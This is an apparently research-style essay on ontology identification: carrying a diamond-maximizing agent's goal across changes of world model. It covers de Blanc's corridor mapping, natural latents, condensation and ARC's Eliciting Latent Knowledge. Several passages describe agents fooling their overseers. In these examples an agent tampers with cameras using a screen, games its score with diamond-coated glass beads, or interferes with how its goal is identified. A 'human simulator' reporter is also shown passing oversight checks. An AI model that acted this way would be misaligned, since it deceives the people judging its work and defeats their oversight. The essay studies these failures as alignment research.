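Yudkowsky wanted a theory in which the agent fills in only part of the lower level and can handle probabilities. He also wanted a general language for such models, with starting probabilities that change with evidence. The half adder example meets the first two demands, but it doesn't provide a general language, because a person wrote both levels by hand. Palessandro's blocks add a test of when an upper level contains enough for a given task. But his construction uses fixed rules for how states change, and it doesn't include starting probabilities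 over multi-level models.

Using several levels could also make it easier to change models. Yudkowsky notes that programmers might be able to handle the problem if most updates leave certain levels intact, or if each update defines how the old and new models relate. If new physics changes only the levels below stones and scratches, a goal tied to stones and scratches carries over without a new description map.

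With this shortcut, the agent may stay at the upper level when the lower one matters. Suppose it makes 3 g glass beads coated with a thin film of diamond. The beads scratch sapphire, so at the upper level the agent may count each one as 3 g of diamond, although almost all of it is glass. The agent would have to look beneath the surface to find this out, and it may have no reason to, because its score is already high.

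## Finding the base description inside the new model

An agent that counts coated beads as diamond can correct itself by looking beneath the surface. After an agent replaces its world model, however, the new model may contain neither beads nor surfaces. To use the judge's verdicts there, the designers have to build a description map from whatever the new model contains.

The base vocabulary may not match the new model. The new model may have no equivalent for a base term, just as special relativity has no single answer to whether two distant events happen "at the same moment". It may split a term in two, as mineralogists did when they found that "jade" covered both jadeite and nephrite. It may merge things the base keeps separate. Or it may represent everything the base needs in a form nobody can read, such as a pattern spread over thousands of numbers in a neural network.

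A split leaves the designers with a choice, which they can ask the judge about, but a merger loses information. Suppose the new model records 3 g of diamond and 2 g of graphite as "5 g of carbon solid". Based on past experience, the description map might give each gram a 60% chance of being diamond, so the expected total is 3 g, which happens to be right. But turning the graphite into diamond in a press would change nothing in this model, so the agent has no reason to use the press.

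### From bridge laws to foreign gestures

Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is several problems that differ greatly in difficulty. Some come from a change in granularity, the size of the parts a model uses to describe things. For example, a model can describe water in terms of molecules or in terms of hydrogen and oxygen atoms. In the easy cases, a "bridge law" links a category in one model to a category in the other, as when physicists identify the temperature of a gas with the average energy of its molecules' motion. A bridge law gives the procedure a ready-made piece of the description map. The program that found bonds by looking for pairs of nuclei with shared electrons used one.

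Multiple realisability is harder. One category at the upper level corresponds to several at the lower level, as when pain involves different brain states in a human and a chimpanzee, or when different combinations of genes produce blue eyes. A law that pairs blue eyes with one combination is wrong for the others. This is less of a problem for a description map than for a definition, because the map goes from new states to descriptions and many states can share a description, but the map must cover all of them. An agent that knows only one combination for blue eyes and searches for it will miss people who have another, and Pärnpuu notes that the agent wouldn't know it had a problem. A base that describes how the eyes look doesn't need a list of genes. Describing pain by behaviour is risky, since behaviour can mislead about what someone feels.

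Pärnpuu considers incommensurability the hardest case, using an example from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that the concepts in Newton's and Einstein's theories of planetary motion have no logical relation to each other and that the theories share only the observations that support them. If he is right, the designers should keep the base close to observation, because nothing else carries over from one theory to the other. But a diamond agent doesn't need the theories' concepts to be logically related. For a stone thrown at 30 metres per second, the two theories give kinetic energies that differ by less than one part in a hundred trillion. A base term such as "heavier than" can pass between them even if "mass" means something different in each.

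In the remaining cases the level of detail stays the same and the context changes. Pärnpuu puts an agent on a grid of four rows with four cells each. The agent can move only left and right, and its goal is to reach the right end. Then the top row grows to five cells while the agent stands in the second row. The new model contains rows, cells and ends, so the description map is easy to write, but nobody has decided whether the last cell of the agent's own row still counts as "the right end". Social conventions cause a similar problem. A raised thumb is an insult in some places and a compliment in others, and a base description that records only the position of the hand omits this difference.

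When an agent's surroundings change, Pärnpuu suggests that it simulate its goal under both the old and new models and keep the model with the higher success rate. For example, a program that learns to write using only letters should accept punctuation marks because its texts then come closer to what people write. The test works in this case because people's texts provide an independent standard. Without one, the test favours models that overstate success. On the tray, a model that counts all carbon solids as diamond reports 5 g and is chosen over the correct model, which reports 3 g.

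### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc builds the map between models automatically. He works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. Each time the agent acts, the model moves from its current state to a new one, with probabilities given by a matrix T for that action. The new state then produces a sensor reading, with probabilities given by a matrix A. The old model's matrices are T0 and A0, and the new model's are T1 and A1. The two models must have the same actions and readings, but they can have different numbers of states, and the states need no labels.

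The method looks for two maps:

- φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states.
- φ⁻¹ turns each old state into a distribution over new states. It need not be an exact inverse of φ.

A good pair of maps, φ and φ⁻¹, lets each model simulate the other. If we translate a state of the new model into the old model with φ, apply an action there, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹, the outcome should match the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should produce the right sensor readings.

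To measure a mismatch de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D. When the true outcome is certain, D is minus the logarithm of the probability that the simulation assigned to it. A simulation that gave the true outcome probability 1 costs nothing, and one that gave it probability 0 costs infinitely much. A search program then adjusts φ and φ⁻¹ to make this total as small as possible:

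Σ D(T1 ‖ φ⁻¹T0φ) + D(A1 ‖ A0φ) + Σ D(T0 ‖ φT1φ⁻¹) + D(A0 ‖ A1φ⁻¹)

The sums run over the available actions, and in each product the matrix on the right applies first. The paper's printed formula has φ⁻¹A0φ and φA1φ⁻¹ in the two terms for sensor readings. Those products are undefined in the corridor example, where φ⁻¹ has four columns and A0 has three rows. The version above follows de Blanc's prose, which requires A0φ to be close to A1 and A1φ⁻¹ to be close to A0.

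His example is the corridor that the agent believed to have four cells and that turns out to have five. The search program started from random values and climbed towards better ones, which led it to several different local optima. The best φ after 10 runs was:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
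| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The readings are correct in every column to within rounding, but the moves are not. An agent that steps right from new cell 2 arrives on new cell 3. In the simulation, φ maps new cell 2 to old cell 2, the step leads to old cell 3, and φ⁻¹ maps that to new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and to new cell 3 with probability only 0.283. No pair of maps can remove every such error, because the old corridor is a step too short.

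De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true at the ends of the corridor and fair for the old model's middle cells, which return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85. It overstates the recovery for the new model's middle cell, which returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to end up in each of the neighbouring cells.

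### Two answers for the second cell

De Blanc's goal of standing at the right end carries over exactly, since the bottom row of the matrix assigns 1 to new cell 5 and 0 to every other cell. He had also thought it just about plausible that the agent should stop one step short of the end, because the corridor was longer than expected, but the matrix assigns that cell 0.

For the goal "the second cell from the left", the answers depend on the method:

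| Goal and method | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end, through φ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second from the left, through φ | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| "One step from the left wall" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Two steps from the right wall" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the two base descriptions explains the number 0.503. In the old corridor, the second cell was both one step from the left wall and two steps from the right wall. In the longer corridor, these are different cells. The matrix gives the best overall fit between the models, so its figure is a compromise between the two descriptions.

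This affects what the agent does. Suppose it can either reach the middle cell for certain or try for cell 2, with a 40% chance of success and no value if it fails. Under the matrix, these options score 0.503 and 0.4, so it chooses the middle cell. Under the base description "one step from the left wall", they score 0 and 0.4, so it tries for cell 2. In easy conditions the agent goes to cell 2 under both methods, so someone watching it there would not see the difference. Pärnpuu reports that the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong ranks a goal with added noise as more dangerous than one that an ontological crisis has scrambled beyond recognition, because people are less likely to notice the change.

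Translation distorts a goal less when its values come in degrees. If the old cells were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones get 0, 1, 1.495, 2 and 3. This keeps the order, but the steps near the middle are about half as large as those at the ends.

De Blanc's answer assumes that the pattern of moves and readings contains everything that matters about the goal. He requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models, so relabelling the states makes no difference. If a door led at random into one of two vaults, one with diamonds and one with glass, and both had the same readings and exits, the method could match the diamond vault to the glass vault without worsening its score.

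Using the base description requires the judge to know which of the cell's features matters. The first description is right if the designers chose the cell for a charging socket near the left wall, and the second is right if they chose it for its distance from a door on the right. Someone must also be able to find the left wall in the new model, which is easy here because the left wall has its own reading.

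The designers can combine the two methods by translating a new state into the old model with φ and then applying the old model's description map. This gives a description map for the new model without any search for base terms. But the resulting map can only produce descriptions that fit the old model, so carbon-14 would again be described as ordinary carbon.

### An agent that never changes its mind about physics

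A critic in an online discussion objected that the kind of agent usually imagined never undergoes such a change. If the designers state both the agent's prior (its starting probabilities) and its utility function in one ontology, new evidence can only shift probability within that ontology. The agent either grows more and more confused or, if the prior is flexible enough, models the strange data using the concepts it already has. The utility function still applies to every state, but it may no longer match reality in the way the designers intended.

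AIXI-atomic behaves in exactly this way, so the objection describes something real.

De Blanc wrote before this objection was raised, but he has a reply to it. In practice, he expects the agent to start with probabilities over many ontologies, which the programmer might specify as a family with adjustable parameters. The programmer writes the utility function for one ontology, and a program translates it to all the others before anyone turns the agent on. The agent therefore starts with a complete utility function and never needs to replace anything. De Blanc uses an old and a new model only to simplify the discussion. He also suggests a version with one large model, in which the programmer values only some states and the agent generalises to the rest.

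This reply still requires the translation, but earlier and for every member of the family. A base description has an advantage here over De Blanc's search, which would have to run again for each corridor length. "One step from the left wall" picks out one cell in any corridor of length three or more, so one short rule covers the whole family.

Translating in advance works only if the family includes something close to the truth. If it doesn't, the agent is in the same position as AIXI-atomic, and its scores won't show this. To detect the problem, the designers could have the agent regularly produce a base description of its leading hypothesis. For AIXI-atomic, that description would mention an enormous computer behind the webcam, where the designers expect a laboratory. This check is a reconstruction, and it takes little work because it uses the old description map and doesn't require anyone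 to judge what counts as diamond.

### Models in a readable language

The designers could also keep the model readable by letting the agent consider only hypotheses written in a language whose structure people understand. On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls this a "transparent prior" and gives causal networks as an unrealistic example of such a language. He believes, though he has not found a proof to cite, that these networks can represent any computer program with limited memory. If so, the restriction need not stop the agent from learning what it has to learn.

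He hopes that in a rich enough language the best hypothesis will already contain diamond as a natural category, say number 803,844 in a list that the programmers can open. The programmers then have to identify the right number, and do so again after every update, unless a program does it for them.

A program can search for a described structure, but the description can easily be too specific. Yudkowsky's pattern for carbon requires six neutrons, so read strictly it matches only carbon-12. It therefore undercounts the carbon in a natural diamond, as the chemist's outdated theory did, although this time the theory is correct. Dropping the neutron requirement fixes the undercount and also admits carbon-14. Yudkowsky suggests separating the formal problem of carrying a goal over to at least carbon-12 from the problem of reclassifying borderline cases.

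A program can instead look for whatever causes a set of pictures that people have labelled as diamonds. Each picture has several causes, so the labels alone don't single out the diamond, but the designers can rule out other causes by varying them. If they photograph many diamonds in several rooms and include glass under the same lamps, only something about the diamonds is present behind every labelled picture and absent behind the others. Yudkowsky proposes a small test problem of this kind, in which the goal concerns the cause of the cause of the agent's sense data. In the diamond example, the webcam's reading comes from light, which comes from the diamond.

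Even if the search succeeds, the agent could exploit it. An agent that gains from having more things match the pattern might produce easy-to-make objects that fit it, or interfere with the collection of labelled pictures. Yudkowsky's list of further work therefore includes showing that the agent has no motive to change how the search identifies its goal.

### Natural latents

These methods all depend partly on luck, because nobody knows whether the new model will contain anything that corresponds to a given term. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a correspondence is guaranteed. They consider two agents whose models make the same predictions but may use different latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations without observing them directly. They apply the result to scientific theories that replace one another, but the two models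 can also be an AI's old and new world models.

Let X1 and X2 be two observations, L a latent variable of the old model and M one of the new model. They use three conditions:

- Agreement means that both models give X1 and X2 the same joint probabilities.
- Mediation means that X1 and X2 are independent of each other once the latent variable is known. L must explain everything the observations have in common, and so must M.
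- Redundancy means that X1 alone is enough to work out L, and so is X2 alone. There are functions f1 and f2 with L = f1(X1) = f2(X2).

A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the motions in one chunk carry almost no information about those in a distant one.

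If L is natural, it is a function of M, whatever M is. For exact redundancy, this follows because X1 and X2 are independent given M, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are too. But f1(X1) and f2(X2) are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Each value of M therefore determines a single value of L.

The converse also holds if L satisfies mediation. The new model could use either X1 or X2 as its latent variable M, since each trivially explains everything the two share. If L has to be a function of M in both cases, X1 alone and X2 alone must each determine L, which is the redundancy condition.

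Real concepts rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove a version that allows for errors, measured in bits of remaining uncertainty. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. If mediation fails by at most e and redundancy by at most r, the uncertainty about L given M is at most e + 2r. In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does it again. The two batches nearly always agree unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability of this is about 6%, and in those cases one batch's result leaves close to a full bit of uncertainty about the other's. The exact value of r is 0.058 bits. Mediation holds exactly, so e is zero, and the theorem guarantees that the uncertainty about the majority side (L) given the coin's bias (M) is at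 most about 0.12 bits.

### Which stones the theorem covers

Applying this to diamond is a reconstruction, and it works for some observations but not others. On the tray of three solids, neither feature was enough by itself, so redundancy fails and the theorem gives no guarantee for "diamond" over that pair of features.

Suppose a jeweller breaks a stone in two and sends the halves to separate laboratories. Each report alone shows whether the stone is diamond. Any new model that explains why the reports agree must contain enough information to determine whether the stone is diamond. The concept "diamond" need not explain everything the halves have in common, such as their colour. The old concept only has to satisfy redundancy, as long as the new model's variables satisfy mediation.

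In Wentworth and Lorell's example of a system with slow and fast changes, a feature that stays the same over a period while everything else becomes scrambled is roughly a natural latent between the beginning and the end. The amount of diamond in a sealed vault is such a feature over a year, since knowing how the atoms vibrate today doesn't help predict how they will vibrate next year.

The short proof also suggests how to build the description map without understanding the new model's internal form. The designers fix a state of the model, have the model predict the first laboratory's report, and apply f1 to that prediction. In the exact case one prediction is enough. Otherwise they can generate many and count how often f1 gives each result. Before the agent changes its model, they could also use the same condition to choose the base vocabulary, by testing whether each term is redundant across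 separate observations.

This recipe is only as reliable as the observations, so a screen in front of the webcam would still fool it. The theorem concerns one fixed set of probabilities for the observations, and an agent that acts on the world in new ways changes them. Independent laboratories make this deception harder, but an agent might learn to deceive two laboratories.

The agreement condition causes a second difficulty, since an agent usually replaces its model because the old one made wrong predictions. The designers can restrict the theorem to observations that the old model predicted correctly, as the old atomic model did for which stones scratch sapphire, but even there the two models' predictions will differ slightly. In the discussion under the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents*, a reply concedes that the theorems don't always hold under approximate agreement, although a version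 based on Solomonoff induction, the prediction method behind AIXI, partly avoids the problem. A commenter there adds that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. Whether an animal is in pain may be one of them.

### What researchers have added since

The redundancy condition above is the strict, or "deterministic", one. In the looser "stochastic" version, each of the three variables L, X1 and X2 only has to account for what the other two have in common. This is easier to test in data but gives a weaker guarantee of translation. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave a proof in August 2025, but one step turned out to be invalid and they could not repair it. *Redux*, a post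 from August 2026, presents a new proof. If the new proof is correct, researchers could look for triples of variables that pass the looser test and then compute the strict latent from them.

A single natural latent also can't represent concepts at several levels, but Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation can. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, from March 2026, explains how the theories are connected. Condensation gives a model a separate latent variable for each group of observations that share something. For any group, the sum of the uncertainties in all the variables that contribute to it is at least as large as the uncertainty in the observations themselves. If the two are equal for every group, the model is a perfect condensation.

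For example, a shipment might contain two stones, each broken into two chips. Every chip shows the colour of the dust in the crate (1 bit), whether its stone is diamond or glass (1 bit), and 3 bits of detail of its own. One chip therefore carries 5 bits. All four together carry 15 bits, made up of 1 for the dust, 2 for the stones, and 12 for the chips' own details.

A model might predict the chips in sequence, each from the ones before it. Its variables add up to 5 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 15 bits, which is perfect for the four chips together. But all 15 bits contribute to the last chip, which carries only 5. A model with one variable for the dust, one for each stone's material and one for each chip's details uses 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 bits for any single chip, which is perfect, and it is also perfect for every other group of chips.

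No natural latent exists over all four chips. The dust colour shows on every chip but doesn't explain why two chips of one stone match. The dust and both materials together explain everything, but no single chip reveals them all. Condensation handles this with variables at two levels, and Eisenstat's agreement theorem covers them. If two models are both perfect condensations of the same observations, each variable, taken together with the more general ones above it, is a function of its counterpart in the other model. The theorem for two natural latents is the special case with a single shared variable. Eisenstat's theorem also has a version for imperfect condensations, in which information may leak between neighbouring concepts.

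The theorem's assumptions are demanding. A learned model may organise its information like the sequence of chips, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. *Condensation and Relevance* compares a condensation to a data structure optimised for a particular set of questions. The base vocabulary would be a natural choice for those questions, but somebody would still have to reorganise the model around it.

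*SharedSAE* (2026) tests whether separately trained AI models share concepts by fitting one dictionary of features to four language models, so that each entry stands for a pattern of activity in all of them. For 88 of the 90 selected entries, a single label, assigned blind, fitted all four models. Artificially strengthening an entry shifted every model towards the same concept. The researchers caution that this doesn't establish that an entry has the same causal role in each model.

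The result is encouraging for designers who fear an unreadable model. It's weaker evidence about cases involving new physics, because language models learn from much the same human writing and would be expected to arrive at the same concepts. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers behind natural latents was more sceptical and thought that anyone applying the theory directly to language models was probably very confused. Even with a reliable dictionary, the designers would have to work out which entries correspond to their base terms, and a program that learned this from labelled examples could learn the wrong correspondence.

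## Learning the translation from a limited number of judged cases

Sometimes nobody will be able to write the description map by hand, because the new model may predict well but consist of millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. The designers have verdicts on only a few thousand scenarios, since the judge had no time for more. They can use these to train a function that maps a state of the new model directly to a verdict, replacing both b1 and E.

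The training data are pairs of a model state and a verdict. To get them, the designers run the model on simple situations, and people decide from the footage and laboratory reports whether there is diamond. The function learns to reproduce their verdicts. Its output is harder to predict for states unlike any in the training data.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written at Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an AI model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will record. The paper's running example is a vault that has to keep a diamond safe. A planning program then searches for actions whose predicted recordings look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so the recordings look good whatever really happens. The model may have to represent the tampering internally to predict this footage,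 but it outputs only the footage.

They wanted a second program, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from EleutherAI, another research group, the usual way to find out what a model represents is to ask it in some form. But the model's answer is also an output, which training may have shaped to please people rather than inform them.

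Two very different reporters can fit the same training data. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes them using two Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by probabilities), one for the predictor and one for how a person understands the world. The "direct translator" matches variables across the two nets, so if the diamond is missing in the predictor's net, it is also missing in the person's. The "human simulator" carries over only the observations, such as the picture on the monitor, and infers the rest as a person would from those observations alone.

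For the diamond agent, the direct translator corresponds to a description map that describes the state correctly, and the human simulator corresponds to one that produces the description a person at the monitor would have written.

### A perfect score for both

Suppose the agent may meet 10,000 scenarios, of which the judge has assessed 1,000. The figures are invented.

| Scenarios | Number | True answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
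|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged, diamond in the vault | 600 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judged, vault empty | 400 | no | no | no |
| Not judged, camera shows the vault as it is | 8,500 | yes or no | correct | correct |
| Not judged, diamond gone, screen in front of the lens shows one | 500 | no | no | yes |

Both reporters score 100% on the judged cases. Over all 10,000 scenarios, the translator is always right, while the simulator is right in 95%. The designers can't see this difference because it lies entirely in the bottom row.

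Even a 5% error rate can be too high, because the agent doesn't pick its scenarios at random. If the reporter estimates amounts, it might score an honest plan at 3 g and a plan with a screen at 1 kg. An agent that takes the highest score will then choose a screen every time.

Judging a random sample would make things worse. About 50 of 1,000 randomly drawn scenarios would have a screen, and a judge at the monitor would answer yes to all of them. The human simulator would match every verdict and the direct translator only about 950, so training would favour the simulator. The same happens with any regular mistake in the verdicts, since a function that has learned the mistake fits the data better than a correct one. The designers would therefore restrict the training data to cases the judge gets right, but both reporters fit those cases equally well.

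When the direct translator and the human simulator both fit the verdicts, something else has to determine which one training produces. Training often favours functions that are simple or quick to compute, but this may not favour the direct translator. It has to extract information from a very large and unfamiliar predictor, so it may become more complicated as the predictor improves. The human simulator needs only the predicted picture and a model of how people reason about pictures.

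One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator always gives the same answer for the same picture, while a translator's answer can change with the predictor's state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter varies its answers without translating, by using the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the observations.

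Suppose a person thinks a closed box has a 60% chance of holding diamond and a 40% chance of holding glass. The reporter scrambles the predictor's state into a number and uses it to answer "diamond" 60% of the time and "glass" otherwise. Its answers vary from state to state, as a translator's would, but carry no information about the box. If 60% of such boxes do hold diamond, the reporter is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, which is worse than always answering "diamond", yet it still earns the reward for variety. ARC adds that where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator, this randomized version is too.

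### A guarantee that would prove too much

A better algorithm might guarantee a trustworthy reporter. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, written in response to ARC's request for feedback, assumes that such an algorithm exists and works out what else it could do.

The argument concerns a question with a true yes-or-no answer in every case of some set C. Within C lies an "easy set", where people always answer correctly, and they can also tell whether a case belongs to it. For the vault, the easy set might contain the plans that use only one of the vault's mechanical devices. The algorithm receives verdicts from the easy set, along with a record of every intermediate value that the predictor computes. It must produce a reporter that meets two requirements:

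- **Caution.** The reporter never answers yes when the true answer is no. It may answer no when the true answer is yes.
- **Reach.** The reporter answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

Each requirement is easy to meet alone. A reporter that always answers no is perfectly cautious, and one that answers at random will eventually say yes outside the easy set.

The algorithm may also assume that the predictor is suitable, meaning that some simple function of the recorded values meets both requirements. Such a function might check whether two particular neurons are active. Without this assumption, the predictor could be a gigantic lookup table for which no such function exists. The write-up doesn't define "simple". A looser standard makes suitable predictors easier to find, but makes it harder for the algorithm to pick out the right function.

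The algorithm can then extend its own training data:

1. The designers run it on the verdicts from the easy set and get a reporter.
2. They add the reporter's new yes cases to the easy set. These labels are reliable, because a cautious reporter's yes is always correct.
3. They train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, that is suitable for the larger set.
4. They run the algorithm again, and keep all the reporters. The group answers yes if any member does, so the group is cautious too.

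With five on-off devices in the vault there are 32 possible plans, and only six of them use at most one device. Each round adds at least one plan to the easy set, so after at most 26 rounds the reporters together answer correctly for all 32. The write-up puts the end point where the easy set covers all of C. The process can end sooner, when the only cases left have the true answer no, and the group already answers no to those. The write-up doesn't prove that the process reaches its end point in general, but for a finite set of cases it must if the designers can always find the next suitable predictor.

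So a small guaranteed step from a narrow set of verdicts leads to correct answers everywhere. The write-up identifies no contradiction in this, but expresses doubt that it can be right, because people adjust their concepts to suit their purposes. Its example is a paragliding event whose organisers recorded which pilots had a licence. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the legal licence. The organisers could reasonably have classified this pilot in more than one way, depending on what they were using the distinction for.

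The verdicts from the easy set contain no information about such purposes. A reporter needs this information to handle unfamiliar cases correctly, or to stop at the right point, since stopping there requires recognising when people would want to rethink the concept. The write-up concludes that no algorithm can give such a guarantee from a finite, narrow set of verdicts. It describes this part of the argument as informal and possibly mistaken.

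A commenter defends the conclusion with the case of a sick dog. A surgical robot finds a plan that turns the dog's whole body into its mirror image. Every organ looks healthy, but many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, so the mirrored dog can't digest any food on Earth and starves. The owner, who doesn't know about this, would have called the dog healthy. Mirroring a diamond does no harm, and neither does rotating a dog. The commenter argues that an algorithm can tell the harmful change from the harmless ones only if it knows what people value in dogs and diamonds.

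The example is weaker than it looks because the owner lacked a fact they didn't know to ask about. Nobody has to weigh values to find out that the dog will starve, and adding "can digest its food" to the base description would solve the problem. The example still shows that judges can agree on every case in a narrow set while relying on something they have never noticed.

### Objections to the argument

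The most serious objection in the comments is that the meaning of C changes partway through. At first C contains only cases where the question has a definite answer, so a diamond ground to dust falls outside it. In the discussion of implications, C seems to include cases where people must first decide what they mean. The argument assumes that the designers can find a suitable predictor for every easy set within C, and this assumption is stronger the larger C is. If C includes the doubtful cases, there was already good reason to reject the assumption, so the strange result is unsurprising. If C excludes them, the algorithm never has to extend anyone's concept.

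Another commenter doubts that the reporter has to answer every question. It could return "ambiguous" for a diamond that somebody takes apart and reassembles molecule by molecule. A planner needs only one good plan that gets a clear yes, so it can avoid the doubtful ones. If people want a future in which nobody burns in a volcano, the planner can choose one where that is clearly true, without classifying every arrangement of molecules as a person or not.

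The reporters might also stop expanding at some natural limit. For instance, anything that follows logically from the judged cases is safe to add, and a process that added only such consequences would stop well short of C. The reach requirement rules this out because each round must add another case, but a useful method need not meet that requirement forever.

One critic estimates that with 500 devices in the vault, the process could need 2^499 rounds, while the universe has had time for only about 2^399 operations since the Big Bang. The reply was that the process only has to be possible in principle.

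The critic also questioned whether perfect caution is realistic, and the reply conceded that the requirement probably needs weakening. This concession affects the argument more than the reply suggests. If each round has a 0.1% chance of adding a false yes, the chance of at least one is about 2.6% after 26 rounds and 63% after 1,000. Each false yes also becomes training data for the next round, so a guarantee for a small step no longer implies one for a large step.

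The same critic argued that verdicts alone can never support the guarantee. A vault with two on-off devices has four possible plans. Suppose the judge has approved three of them but hasn't yet judged the fourth, which uses both devices. The fourth plan is safe in one possible world and unsafe in another. The verdicts so far are identical in both worlds, so an algorithm that uses only verdicts must produce the same reporter in both. That reporter isn't cautious if it approves the fourth plan in the world where the plan is unsafe, and it has no reach if it rejects the plan in the world where it is safe.

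The predictor's record therefore has to supply the missing information, but it may contain both a direct translator's function and a human simulator's, and both fit the verdicts. The write-up assumes only that a good function exists, and an algorithm that always chose it would already solve ARC's problem.

Another comment under *implications of automated ontology identification* points out that people learn each other's concepts from a handful of examples and can often see that the other person has understood. The commenter adds that this isn't much of a "black box" process, since people can ask why someone gave an answer and make up odd cases to try on each other.

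The write-up says its argument rules out interpreting a model automatically from a narrow set of verdicts, but not interpreting it piece by piece. The procedure here doesn't need the guarantee, because the judge can decide unfamiliar cases as the agent meets them, and those decisions add information about purposes that the original verdicts lacked. This use of the judge is a reconstruction, and it depends on the agent noticing that a case is unfamiliar.

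### Running the learning again

An objection in the comments on Arbital's page, probably by Christiano, suggests another use for the verdicts, which is to rerun the original learning process under the new physics. The copy of the page on the mirror site Arbital Greaterwrong shows no name next to the comment, but Christiano signed a similar, much shorter one under Yudkowsky's page on the diamond maximizer, where he doubted that making diamond is much easier than what people really care about.

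On this view, the designers of a diamond agent would keep their labelled pictures and laboratory reports. When the agent adopted a nuclear model, it would search that model for whatever best explained the labels, without needing to translate from the old model or be told that carbon has six protons.

The commenter also expects information to flow the other way, so that the system can revise its physics using its beliefs about what words refer to. For example, an agent that has learned that jewellers use one word for a certain group of stones has some reason to expect those stones to have something in common under a new theory.

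In a later comment, the same person reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently had the same response and thought it a serious objection. When pressed, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, had fallen back on a subtler justification for the problem. The commenter knew of no public text that explained this justification.

Relearning has something important in common with the procedure here, because in both the verdicts outlast the model.

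But when the process is run again, the two reporters would once more fit the verdicts equally well. Suppose the first run produced a human simulator. Nobody would have noticed, because it matched every verdict, and the second run might well produce another one. The goal would then stay the same through the change of physics, but it would still be a goal about pictures. Or the first run might produce a translator and the second a simulator. The agent's behaviour would then change even though the verdicts and what its designers wanted had not.

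The designers can guard against the second case by keeping the old function and comparing its answers with the new one's on scenarios that both models can represent, including those no judge has assessed. Where the two functions disagree, the designers put those cases to the judge next. Agreement is less informative, since both functions may share a fault.

### Checks on a finished translation

A reviewer can test a learned translation in several ways without understanding the model's internals. Two of the checks below work only if the learned function returns base descriptions, which is a good reason to train it to return those instead of only verdicts.

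| Check | What the reviewer does | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases | Keeps 200 judged cases out of training and tests on them | A function that has memorised the other cases | Errors in cases the judge can't assess |
| Relabelling the states | Shuffles the order of the model's internal numbers, trains again and compares verdicts | A function that relies on where the model happens to store something | A human simulator, which uses only the predicted picture |
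| There and back | Turns a state into a description, finds states that fit it and compares them with the original | Facts that the description leaves out | A consistent swap, such as "glass" for "diamond" in both directions |
| Two bases | Describes each state in two vocabularies and has the judge decide on each separately | A fault in one vocabulary | A fault that both take from the same cameras |

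Held-out cases give the most precise result. If the function gets all 200 right, its error rate on cases of that kind is probably below 1.5%, because a function with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. This estimate has a serious limitation, since the agent's own plans may lead to quite different cases.

Relabelling applies de Blanc's principle that only a model's structure should matter. A reporter that reads neuron 137 passes if, once retrained, it finds the same quantity in its new position. Translating there and back would have exposed the error at the middle cell of de Blanc's corridor, which usually came back as one of its neighbours. The swap in the table is harder to catch this way, because if a map translates every diamond as glass and every glass bead as diamond, and the return map does the same, each state comes back unchanged. A few judged cases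 would reveal the mistake, so a reviewer should combine them with the round trip.

Agreement between two bases is stronger evidence when their errors are more independent. One base might use scratching and burning, and the other density and how well the stone conducts heat. If each gives a wrong verdict in 5% of cases and the errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 0.25%. But if all four measurements reach the judge through one hacked computer, both can be wrong in the same 5%.

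A human simulator can pass all four checks. To distinguish it from a translator, the designers can stage cases where they know the truth but the footage is misleading. For example, they can remove the diamond, put a screen showing it in front of the lens, and ask the reporter whether the diamond is there. If the reporter says yes, it is simulating the person at the monitor. If it says no, it may be a translator, or it may be predicting what the people who staged the trick would say. A reporter that predicts their answers would fail on the first trick they couldn't have detected.

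The Alignment Research Center later looked for a test based on explaining why sensors normally give a certain reading, then checking whether the same explanation covers a new case. If someone has tampered with the sensors, the reading has a different cause and needs a different explanation. The center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through an example in the Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that change over time according to simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. The rules are written only in terms of cells, so finding gliders is a small version of finding diamond in a model made of nuclei.

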